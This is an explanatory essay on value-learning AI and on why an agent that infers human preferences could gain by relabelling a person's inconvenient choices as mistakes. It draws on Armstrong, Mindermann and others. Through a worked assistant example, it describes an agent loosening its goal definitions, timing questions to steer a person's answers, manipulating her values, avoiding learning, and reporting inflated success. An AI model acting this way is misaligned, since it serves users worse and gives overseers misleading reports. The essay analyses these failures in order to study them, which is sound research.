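# Incentives for a value-learning agent to relabel human choices as mistakes

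## What is a value learner, and why must it decide which choices are mistakes?

A value learner is an agent that infers what a person values, mostly from what the person does and says, and then acts to satisfy those values. This is an alternative to writing an agent's goals by hand, which tends to go wrong even in simple settings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained on the game's score never finished the course and instead collected points by crashing round in circles. *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, traces the proposal to learn values to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, bases a general design for AI on it. In this design, the machine's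 only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

### From behaviour to a reward function

A value learner usually records what it has learned as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person values more. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the reward function over complete histories, so the number applies to the whole sequence of actions and observations, not just the final outcome. The reward function is the agent's account of what the person wants. This account may be wrong, and nobody can check it directly because nobody can observe a person's reward function.

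Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Suppose a woman walks past a donut store every day at noon and eats at a vegetarian cafe further on. If she liked donuts best, she would have stopped at the store, so her walk is evidence for reward functions that rank the cafe highest. To quantify this evidence, a Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed walk if that candidate were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

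That definition depends heavily on the assumption that behavior is optimal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a version of the lunch walk in which this assumption fails. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. A second, identical donut store is closer to where she started. If she wanted donuts, she walked further than she had to, and if she wanted the cafe, she never got there, so her route is suboptimal either way.

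Evans and colleagues explain Alice's choice by hyperbolic discounting, in which the first bit of delay reduces a reward's value much more than each later bit does. In the simplest version, an outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1+d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. At her front door, Alice prefers the cafe. At the door of the donut store, she prefers the donut, because it is immediate and the cafe is not. She also fails to foresee this change, or she would have taken a different route.

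An assistant that assumes Alice's lunch reflects her values will conclude that she likes donuts best and will help her get them. It treats her error as one of her values and then acts on it more efficiently than she did.

This would matter less if the aim were imitation. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that machine learning usually treats a more accurate model as a better one, but an agent built on a perfectly accurate model of a person would do what that person would have done, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the agent needs an account of human error to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard and which to keep. Christiano therefore considers this account the central part of the approach. He grants that a crude account is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another,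 but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

### The mistake model

So the learner has to infer both a reward function and a mistake model. The mistake model is the assumed link from a person's values to their choices, and it determines which choices count as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this model a planner and write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, which is a full list of what the person would do in each situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those values and failings would behave exactly as this person does.

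Alice's lunches fit more than one pair. She might like donuts best and now and then end up somewhere else by accident, or she might like the cafe best and give in when a donut is close at hand. The first pair would have an assistant route her past the donut store and the second would have it route her round. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the multiplicity is general, and that a complete record of behaviour does not remove it.)

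By far the most common mistake model treats people as noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it as follows for a person choosing an option c from a set of options, where r(c) is the reward of what c leads to:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all options c′)

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options. The parameter β measures how rational they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity they always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person's average reward is within a fixed distance of the best available, and that their behaviour is otherwise as random as possible (maximum entropy). They also show that the formula applies to many kinds of behaviour. For example, switching off a robot counts as a choice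 because the person could have left it running.

The formula allows only for mistakes that are independent, random, and rarer when more is at stake. Suppose a learner considers just two hypotheses about Alice, that the cafe is worth one unit more to her than donuts or one unit less. Under the formula, each donut lunch multiplies the odds in favour of donuts by e^β, and each cafe lunch divides them by the same factor. After two donut lunches and one cafe lunch, the odds for donuts are e^β to 1, which is about 2.7 to 1 if β = 1 and about 20 to 1 if β = 3. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows more generally that when the person errs, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. More data doesn't help if the errors all favour the same option. With β = 1, thirty lunches in the same two-to-one proportion bring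 the odds to roughly 22,000 to 1. If Alice actually prefers the cafe but keeps giving in to temptation, the learner will be nearly certain, wrongly, that she prefers donuts.

Evans and colleagues tested a richer version of this case with three episodes. The agent ate donuts in the first and last, and in the second it took a longer route to the cafe that avoided the tempting store. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. Their own model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. When they showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) chose the cafe. An even split is within that margin, so the result barely supports the 0.59, but it does suggest that people consider more than the number of visits when they infer someone's preferences.

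Procrastination gives a starker example. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last possible day. After six days, a learner that allows only for random noise in her choices is very confident that she does not care about the paper. When she writes it, the learner's estimate of how much she cares returns to only slightly above where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole episode to noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she does not care. A learner makes a similar error when it overlooks what a person doesn't know. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and the learner assumes she knew it was closed, it will infer that she wanted a walk.

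Researchers know these weaknesses well. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that random noise in actions leaves out mistaken plans and mistaken goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the reward of each option perfectly, which is a poor model of limited human reasoning. Noisy rationality is still the default. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) lists its uses, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons between answers. He also shows that the formula follows from a small set of axioms. The central axiom is that the relative preference between two options should not depend on what else is available, and he acknowledges that it fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose a person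 likes donuts and the cafe equally and splits her lunches evenly between them. If a second, identical donut store opens, the formula predicts donuts two days out of three, so if she keeps splitting her lunches evenly, she will appear to prefer the cafe.

One improvement is to let the learner judge each choice separately. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the probability D that a human judgement reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β for that judgement to logistic(k(θ − D)), where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes it. A judgement that looks sound gets a β near 1 and counts almost fully, while one that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly counts. They tested this on questions with known answers, using labels that favoured the biased answer, by default three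 times out of four. The resulting models preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the correction.

This is a working system in which a machine decides which human choices to discount. It works on questions where something other than the person's values determines what counts as a mistake. One example is the Linda problem, in which most people judge it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Probability theory shows that this judgment is wrong, regardless of the person's values. There is no such independent standard for most of what a value learner has to interpret.

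### Is there a fact about what someone really wants?

*Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) reports an example of this harder kind, which Owain Evans gave in an interview. You have promised to clean the house, but at the last minute a friend invites you to a party and you can't resist going. Your choice could reflect either a bias or a value of living for the moment. If it was a bias, a helpful agent would remind you of the promise next time, or perhaps not mention the invitation until the house is clean. If you were acting on a value, the agent would book you a taxi to the party.

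There may be no single right reading for the agent to find. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Learning values, or defining them?* by comparing two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has looked closely enough to be sure, but the question has a definite answer, which a probe in the right place would have found. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Argentina won by the official result, but Diego Maradona scored their first goal with his hand, which the rules forbid and the referee missed. Everyone already has the relevant facts, so whether this was a proper victory depends on what one means by victory.

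Armstrong thinks the question "what does this person really want?" usually resembles the football question. Papers on value learning tend to assume that a person has a true reward function R and to offer a procedure P for estimating it. In his view, most of them provide only P, which is in effect a proposed definition of human values. He argues that assuming a true R does practical harm because it makes people slower to suspect that P might mislead them. When P gives odd results, they try to bring it closer to R, which nobody has defined, instead of asking whether P is a good definition.

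Realists reply that true values exist and are only hard to find. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* supports this view by pointing to how people ordinarily talk. They say things like "I thought I wanted that", or decide that some ambition was more of a social script than a value of their own. They talk as though they have beliefs about their values that could be wrong, and the essay treats this as strong evidence that something in the mind does work that way. Horter and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they try to recover the preferences a person would have expressed without the bias.

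The observation is good evidence against any view that a person's values are whatever the latest procedure returns. It is weaker evidence that every case has an answer. Someone can discover that she never wanted to be a lawyer even if there is nothing similar to discover about one Saturday night. Armstrong says that his advice applies even if the realists are right, because no one yet has a satisfactory definition of the true R to aim at.

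If there is a hidden fact about the party, a value learner that calls it a lapse is either right or wrong, and later evidence might expose an error. If the answer depends on a definition, the agent has some freedom in choosing one, and it may not choose impartially if its score depends on the values it ends up with.

### Reinterpreting, steering and changing

An agent could arrive at a more convenient account of the party-goer in several ways, which are easy to confuse. One is to reinterpret her choice to go to the party. The agent changes neither the record nor the person, but reclassifies the choice from "shows what she wants" to "was a mistake", or the reverse. Relabelling means doing this without evidence that warrants it.

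The agent could instead influence the evidence it receives by choosing when to ask and whom to ask. Davey notes that people asked at bedtime tend to say they value early exercise, but on a cold morning the same people value staying in bed. An agent with an incentive to learn that the party was a lapse can ask on Sunday morning, when the dishes are dirty, rather than on Saturday night. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who learns which career to want by asking a parent, and who can choose which parent to ask.

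Or it could change the person, for instance by wearing down her taste for parties until it is gone. Human values can change somewhat, as noted on LessWrong, and a capable AI could affect them.

The incentive to relabel is an incentive to reinterpret a person's choices. One way to do this is to steer the evidence, since a well-timed answer gives the agent grounds for the label it preferred. Changing the person is a separate danger, and it is relevant to relabelling only if the change alters how the agent interprets her choices. For example, the agent might talk her into regretting the party and then use the regret as proof that she had never wanted to go.

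## How could an agent gain by calling an inconvenient choice a mistake?

An agent that learns a concept to make predictions has different incentives from one that learns a concept to act on it. Armstrong (2016), in *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, explains this with chocolate bars. "Chocolate bar" would be extremely hard to define precisely, but an AI that dealt with people would probably learn the concept well enough to know what they meant when they asked for one. An accurate concept helps such an AI predict what people will buy and eat, while a sloppy one only causes errors.

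Now suppose the AI's goal is to create chocolate bars, and its programmers left it to learn part of the definition itself. A looser definition makes the goal easier to reach, so the AI no longer aims only for accuracy. In Armstrong's extreme case, it settles on "any collection of more than one atom", by which it has already succeeded. He describes this as basically Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

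This can happen even if the AI understands what chocolate is. It still has to deal with people who want real chocolate, so Armstrong expects it to also keep an accurate concept under a different name. It would use the accurate concept to understand the world and the loose one to count its successes. He therefore thinks greater intelligence does not solve the problem, because a very clever AI could know exactly what its makers meant and still have a goal that refers to something else.

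### From chocolate bars to mistakes

A value learner's goal is similarly incomplete, because what the person values depends on which of her choices were mistakes. If the agent decides which choices were mistakes, it helps define its own goal.

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) applies the chocolate-bar post's argument to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and to a cooperative version of it (CIRL), in which a person who knows the reward function works with a machine that doesn't. Armstrong argues that any agent whose goal depends on what it learns has an incentive to learn a goal that is easy to satisfy. Programmers might try to prevent this by partly defining terms like "bias" and "bounded rationality" (the limits on how much a person can think through). Armstrong thinks this would fail because the agent would fill in the rest of each definition in whatever way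 made its goal easier to satisfy.

He also doubts that a better grasp of psychology would help. His example is an alief, an automatic attitude that resembles a belief. Someone on a transparent balcony may believe she is safe but "alieve" that she is in danger. This concept would be useful to an AI whose only goal was to predict people, but an AI that gained from a convenient account of their values could use it to blur the distinctions between what a person knows, what she prefers and where she is biased. It could treat her fear as a preference for staying off balconies or as a bias to overrule, whichever made its task easier.

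Relabelling would also be harder to notice than a silly definition of chocolate. Nobody would accept that two atoms make a chocolate bar, but people do make mistakes, and it is often true that someone didn't really want what she chose. Checking the agent's predictions wouldn't reveal the relabelling either, because accounts that disagree about a person's mistakes can predict her behaviour equally well.

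The incentive exists when four conditions hold together:

1. The agent's goal contains a term whose meaning is still open.
2. The agent settles that meaning, or can influence how it is settled.
3. The agent's score depends on the meaning it settled on.
4. Some of the possible meanings let the agent achieve more than others.

The incentive to pick a convenient meaning disappears if any of these conditions is missing. A factory robot with a complete specification of the bar has nothing to define. If a panel of tasters decides what counts as chocolate, and the robot can't influence the panel, it has to make what they like. An agent that only predicts what people will eat can define chocolate any way it likes, but its score depends on what they eat. If every available definition were equally easy to meet, the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

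### A worked example

In an invented example, Ana keeps travelling to see her mother, who lives far away. Her assistant, a value learner, has two explanations for these trips. Either Ana values the visits, or she goes out of guilt and really wants to rest, in which case the trips are mistakes. The assistant gives the first explanation a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

The assistant has time to arrange one thing this week. Trains are unreliable, so an attempt to arrange a visit succeeds with probability 0.3. An attempt to arrange a restful evening at home succeeds with probability 0.95. Each outcome is worth 1 under the account that favours it and 0 under the other.

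| Plan | Score if Ana values the visits | Score if the visits are mistakes | Expected score at weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange a visit | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Arrange a restful evening | 0 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

If the weights are fixed, the assistant arranges a visit, because the expected score is 0.24, compared with 0.19 for a restful evening. But if it can first choose an account and then score itself by that account, it can expect at most 0.3 by deciding that Ana values the visits and 0.95 by deciding that they are mistakes. So it calls the visits mistakes and arranges a restful evening.

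The 0.95 is the assistant's nominal value, the score it expects under the reward function it ends up with. Under the original weights, the same evening is worth 0.19, less than the 0.24 the assistant would have got by arranging a visit. The assistant reports a much better result even though it has learned nothing new about Ana and serves her worse.

The assistant is just as uncertain about Ana when the weights are fixed, and then it has no reason to relabel anything, so uncertainty alone does not create the incentive. Uncertainty does give the assistant a reason to find out more. Suppose Ana knows what she wants and would answer honestly if asked. There is a 0.8 chance that she will say she values the visits, after which the assistant can expect 0.3, and a 0.2 chance that she will say she wants rest, after which it can expect 0.95. Asking first therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.3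 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.43, compared with 0.24 for acting at once. This incentive is good because the assistant can benefit from it only by learning what Ana wants.

*Rigged reward learning* separates these two incentives with a graph of the best score an agent can expect at each weight, assuming it learns nothing more. If w is the weight on Ana valuing the visits, that score is the larger of 0.3w and 0.95(1 − w). It is 0.24 at the current weight of 0.8, 0.3 when w = 1 and 0.95 when w = 0. The incentive to learn is the gap between this curve and the straight line joining its two ends, which at w = 0.8 is 0.43 − 0.24 = 0.19. The incentive to bias the result comes from the shape of the curve, because an agent that can move w will move it to where the curve is higher.

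If the curve is a horizontal line, the agent has no incentive to learn or to bias the result. This would be the case if the assistant could bring Ana's mother to stay for a quiet weekend and this plan scored 0.95 under both accounts. If the two accounts were equally easy to satisfy but required different plans, the assistant could still have an incentive to declare itself certain. For example, if a restful evening also succeeded with probability only 0.3, declaring certainty would raise the assistant's score from 0.24 to 0.3. The gain would be the same whichever account it chose, so it would have a reason to decide too early but no reason to favour "mistake".

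The assistant can gain with only partial control. It gains once it pushes w below about 0.747, because 0.95(1 − w) is then more than the 0.24 it started with. That takes a shift of just over five percentage points, which would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary change of opinion.

The assistant could also choose a restful evening without relabelling anything. With fixed weights, it should arrange a visit only if w is above 0.76. If it honestly gave the visits a weight of 0.7, it would be right to arrange the restful evening, because the evening's higher chance of success would more than make up for its goal being less probable. To tell relabelling from good judgement, someone would have to know how the assistant arrived at its weights.

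*Reward function learning* illustrates the difference control makes with an agent that doesn't know what is right and can look it up on a list. If the agent can only read the list, it does best by reading carefully, but if it can also write on the list, it can do better by changing the entry.

### Three routes to control over the label

The assistant can gain most directly by choosing what counts as a mistake. The designers tell it to satisfy Ana's values "apart from mistakes" and leave it to work out what a mistake is. It can then gain without any change in the evidence, by adopting a reasonable-sounding rule that also covers the trips, such as "choices made under a sense of obligation are mistakes". The more rules it may consider, the easier the goals it can find. For example, a rule that treated all of Ana's requests as mistakes might leave her with no wishes except to be left alone, which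 the assistant could satisfy perfectly by doing nothing.

An agent can also get the label it wants by influencing the evidence, even if the designers fix the rule that turns evidence into weights. In a comment on his CIRL post, Armstrong describes a robot that must learn whether a person wants a delivery at home or at the office, where the office trip takes more energy. If the rule is "deliver to wherever the person says, if asked", the robot will make the person say "home" if it can. Ana's assistant could likewise ask about the visits late on Sunday, just after a long and miserable journey.

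An honest question doesn't give the assistant this kind of control. Before Ana answers, the assistant expects w to rise to 1 with probability 0.8 and fall to 0 with probability 0.2, so its expected value stays at 0.8. The Sunday question moves the average only because the rule ignores when the assistant asked. A rule that allowed for Ana's tiredness would give her answer less weight. Stating the exact conditions for steering requires a formal account of the learning process. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes how steering can lead an agent to pick an action that is worse under every candidate reward function, because the action also determines which function counts as correct.

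Selection from outside can favor an agent that calls inconvenient choices mistakes, even if the agent isn't scheming. Suppose a company builds two versions of Ana's assistant. One treats repeated trips as evidence of what a person values, and the other treats them as signs of guilt. Neither version can change its interpretation or plans to. The company measures each by the share of inferred preferences that it satisfies. For users like Ana, the first version infers a wish to visit and satisfies it 30% of the time, while the second infers a wish to rest and satisfies it 95% of the time. The company therefore keeps the second version, as would an automatic training process that used the same measure.

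In this case the agent that acts does not choose the definition, but the system as a whole, including the company, still meets all four conditions. The cause is the company's measure, which takes each version's own account of Ana as the standard of success. If the company asked users a month later whether they were glad of what the assistant had arranged, the version that infers guilt would lose its automatic advantage. (Users' answers can go wrong in other ways, for example if the assistant has influenced them.)

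A commenter on the chocolate-bar post noted that simple AI systems often adopt a simpler version of a goal than their programmers intended, and that nobody had shown whether they do this from limitation or from motivation. An agent can misread people without gaining from it. Armstrong imagines one that treats the hypothalamus, a small region of the brain, as the person and the rest of the brain as complicated noise. He presents this as a separate problem, since an agent that honestly tries to learn could make the same error. But if an honest error happens to make the goal easier, it will look like success to anyone who selects agents by their own scores. Selection can then preserve a misreading that began as a limitation, so the outcome may be the same as if the agent had been motivated.

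### Would a sensible design have this problem?

Critics objected at once that Armstrong had built the failure into his example. Richard Loosemore, an AI developer, commented on *Learning values versus learning knowledge* that Armstrong left a term in the goal underspecified, gave no reason for doing so, and then observed that the AI could exploit the gap. Loosemore pointed out that all definitions are incomplete, and that people cope with this very well without exploiting the weakness of every definition they know. He made an exception for teenagers, who say they have taken out the garbage when they have emptied the wastebasket in their own room.

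Loosemore's teenager supports Armstrong's argument more than Loosemore seems to have intended. The teenager knows what his parents meant by "garbage", but he uses the narrow meaning because it saves him work and he hopes to be judged by it. Most people cope with loose definitions partly because other people judge the result, as the parents can by looking in the kitchen. Loosemore is right that an incomplete definition is harmless by itself. It becomes harmful only when someone gains from completing it in a particular way.

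Another commenter, drawing on Loosemore's work, extended the objection to the agent's design. Armstrong's AI knows what chocolate is, yet its goal uses a different definition. The commenter argued that this can happen only if the designers separate the goals from the knowledge that the AI keeps updating, which would take extra effort and serve no purpose, like building a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button. In the commenter's view, a sensible AI would apply everything it knew about chocolate to the instruction to make some. The commenter added that if a critic assumes an AI understands language well enough to talk its way out of confinement, it is fair to assume that the AI can use the same ability to understand its instructions.

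Sotala (2015) accepts part of this case in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, a response to the paper in which Loosemore first made it. He treats the claim that human values are hard for an AI to grasp as a special case of the claim that concepts in general are complicated and depend on context. This suggests that an AI that had become good at grasping concepts in general would also be good at grasping human values.

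Armstrong replied that the AI could apply its knowledge to its goals but would not necessarily do so. Its design has to make it use its knowledge honestly for this purpose. The programmers can't achieve this with an instruction in English, because they would first have to build the AI to follow such instructions. Besides connecting the goals to the knowledge, the designers must ensure that the labels in the goal converge on the meaning they intended. When another commenter proposed the goal of making things that as many people as possible understand to be chocolate bars, Armstrong answered that this only rephrased one requirement in ordinary language as another.

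For chocolate bars, the objection now looks stronger than the reply. Large language models use the same network to interpret instructions and to store knowledge of the world, and they rarely misunderstand "chocolate bar". Designers evidently do not need to keep goals and knowledge separate, and Armstrong's AI with its own absurd definition of an ordinary word now looks like a poor guide to how such systems fail.

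The objection is much weaker for "mistake" than for "chocolate". By using all its knowledge, an assistant can find a meaning of "chocolate" that nearly everyone shares. When it does the same for Ana's mistakes, it will find that she feels guilty when she stays at home, is tired when she gets back, and is glad she went. It will also know several respectable theories of what a mistake is. On one, Ana is mistaken if she later regrets the choice. On another, she is mistaken if she would have chosen differently after calm reflection. The trips may be mistakes on one theory but not on the other. Connecting the goal to this knowledge gives the assistant more possible meanings, and it still has to choose one.

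Armstrong similarly said in the comments that filling gaps in a definition often takes creativity as well as learning. He later worked on this as "concept extrapolation", the subject of AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). One example in the interview is mass, a concept physicists had to extend when they adopted special relativity. The old concept has more than one successor, including rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Someone who understood the old concept perfectly would still have had to decide which of these to call "mass". Physicists had little to gain from choosing the easier one, but a value learner that has to extend "mistake" to a case like Ana's may have a lot to gain from its choice.

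Protection against wireheading, in which an agent gives itself the maximum reward, may not stop the agent from relabeling choices as mistakes. One could object that an agent willing to rewrite its goals to make them easier could also wirehead, so any AI that does useful work must already have some protection, which should also stop it from loosening its definitions. But a wireheading agent interferes with its goal, whereas Ana's assistant can relabel her choices while leaving its goal exactly as the designers wrote it, because that goal tells it to work out which of her choices were mistakes. A safeguard that only forbids changes to the goal would not prevent this.

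### Fixing the target in the past, or in the present

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more technical reply in the comments on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. As she understands CIRL, the agent treats the person's true reward function as a historical fact. Whether Ana valued the visits was settled before the assistant started work, so it can't make "mistake" the right answer. It can still adopt that answer, but it has no reason to, because it expects a restful evening to be worth 0.19 whichever answer it adopts.

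Christiano took the same side and could find only two ways for the incentive to appear. The designers might tell the agent directly how to update on what it observes, without a model of how preferences cause behaviour, or they might use a model in which the agent's own actions help to cause the person's preferences. He thought designers would do neither, and said he could not construct a Bayesian agent that manipulated people in the way Armstrong described.

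Armstrong agreed that a target the agent can't influence would remove the incentive, but objected that such a target is not easy to build and that most proposals for value learning don't have one. Christiano conceded that it is very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences. They disagreed less about the logic than about which systems people would build. The reply also depends on there being a past fact about what Ana wanted, and on the assistant's model pointing to it. If there is no such fact, someone still has to choose a definition of what she wanted.

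Another proposal from these discussions is for the agent to act on its current estimate of the person's preferences. The assistant would score every plan by its current weights of 0.8 and 0.2, including any plan that would lead it to change those weights. Relabelling the visits and arranging a restful evening would score 0.19, so the assistant gains nothing by relabelling. This works even if there is no fact about what Ana wants, because the assistant only needs an estimate and a rule against scoring its plans by a later one.

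However, such an assistant may have an incentive not to learn. Suppose it could ask Ana and would then act on her answer. With probability 0.8 she says she values the visits and it arranges one, which scores 0.24 by today's weights. With probability 0.2 she says she wants rest and it arranges that, which scores 0.19 by the same weights. Asking therefore scores 0.23 on average, slightly less than the 0.24 it gets by not asking. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives agents a motive to manipulate the process that selects their values. In this example, the assistant would only need to avoid asking Ana.

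The proposed solution is for the agent to also learn what the person wants from it along the way, including that she wants it to keep learning about her. If Ana would like the assistant to check with her before it rearranges her weekends, this wish becomes part of the current estimate and can easily outweigh a loss of 0.01. The assistant then has to learn this wish correctly, but that is probably easier than learning whether guilt is why she goes, since she can tell the assistant that she wants to be asked.

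Neither Taylor's reply nor this one prevents selection by the assistant's developers. Even an assistant that never relabels a choice starts with weights and a mistake model. If its developers tried several versions and kept the one that rated its own users as most satisfied, the assistant already favored the convenient reading before it met Ana.

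## Why can't more observation settle which choices are mistakes?

An agent can relabel choices only as far as the evidence allows. To examine whether more observation would reduce the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already has all possible behavioural evidence. It knows the person's whole policy and the environment she acts in, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. In a shorter version of the argument, Armstrong also lets the agent study the wiring of her brain.

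The agent still has to split the policy into values and mistakes, and the policy is compatible with any values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some mistake model turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a mistake model that returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose Alice, who sets off for the cafe but ends up in the donut store, faces just two decisions: which of two ways to go from her front door, and whether to go into the donut store when she passes it. She then has four possible policies. Suppose also that there are only two candidate reward functions, one that ranks the cafe highest and one that ranks donuts highest. A mistake model assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 mistake models. Four of them assign Alice's actual policy to the cafe reward function,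 and four assign it to the donut reward function. A learner that considers all sixteen equally likely gives her behaviour a probability of 1/4 under either reward function, so it ends up as unsure as it began. To learn anything, it has to treat some mistake models as more likely than others from the start.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the person prefers, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes much of the remaining ambiguity. If the person may be irrational, watching her in more environments may not help, because a model of her mistakes that doesn't depend on her values can fit her behavior in all of them.

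### Three extreme readings of one person

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that nobody would believe. In one, the person is perfectly rational and values exactly what she does. The reward function gives 1 to the action she takes in each situation and 0 to every other, and the mistake model has her pick the highest immediate reward. Alice then values setting off for the cafe when she is at home and a donut when she is at the donut store. She never makes a mistake, so an assistant that adopts this reading cannot improve on what she does.

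Reversing both signs gives a person whose values are the opposite of her real ones and who always picks the worst option by those reversed values. Under this reading, every choice she makes is a mistake. The two reversals cancel out, so the predicted choices stay the same, but an assistant that adopts this reading would always work against her.

The person's behaviour may also have nothing to do with her values. Armstrong and Mindermann pair this indifferent mistake model with a reward function that is zero everywhere, but it fits every other reward function equally well. That includes one that the world already satisfies, under which an assistant gets a perfect score by doing nothing. In this extreme case of relabelling, the assistant discards everything a person has ever done as evidence of what she wants, whereas Ana's assistant had to explain away only one habit.

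Regret measures how much worse an agent does by acting on a wrong reading. It is the best score available under the person's true reward function minus the score the agent's behaviour actually gets. Suppose an agent must pick one of two options for someone, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Whichever option it picks, its regret could be as high as 2, because that option might be worth −1 and the other 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues generalises this: an agent with no idea of the true reward function cannot guarantee less than half the worst possible regret. This is what Armstrong and Mindermann, who use the theorem, mean by "high regret". The theorem concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including many that no human has, so it does not predict how badly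 a typical value learner would do.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists often break a tie between theories by choosing the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description of it. They show that the extreme pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

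A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the mistake model to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The extreme pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a short program can build each of them from it. For the perfectly rational pair, the program looks up what the person does in each situation, assigns that action a reward of one and every other action zero, and adds an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The complexity of each extreme pair is therefore within a constant of that of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both signs of the true pair adds only two minus signs to its program, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

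Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the extreme ones. If so, a learner that prefers simplicity would favour a wrong pair over the true one. One reason they give for the conjecture is that the true pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, so any particular set of judgements adds information that is not in the policy.

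Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't single out the true pair, because the true pair could then at best roughly tie with the extreme ones. A negligible difference in length can still make a decisive difference in probability. A learner that halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit of program would favour one pair by about a thousand to one over another that is ten bits longer. This might even favour the true pair over its opposite, which needs the extra minus signs. But the size of the difference depends on the programming language, and it would have to outweigh all the detail about human biases before it favoured the true pair over the extreme ones.

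Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent pair. Requiring the mistake model and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three extreme pairs, but a learner could still use one extreme pair in some situations and another in the rest.

However, machine learning systems do not search for the shortest program. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote an introduction to Armstrong's post, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the methods engineers use to keep learned models simple. He still finds it suggestive. A language model also learns from a huge amount of text in which people discuss each other's mistakes, so it is very unlikely to conclude that everyone wants the opposite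 of what they do. That text contains human judgements about mistakes, which a record of behaviour alone does not.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a normative assumption. It specifies what counts as a preference or a mistake, and it can't be learned from behaviour alone. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree in these judgements.

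### Common sense, speech and brain data

The assumptions people share make it easy to reject particular reward functions, but Armstrong argues that a vast number would remain. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader described picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when the alternative was a stab in the gut. The anti-rational reading implies that this person wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent reading, with zero reward, implies that they did not care. The reader thought this one example was enough to discard both readings, and that a large set of examples would leave few harmful reward functions. Armstrong replied that adding enough information to pick out the right reward function would amount to writing it by hand.

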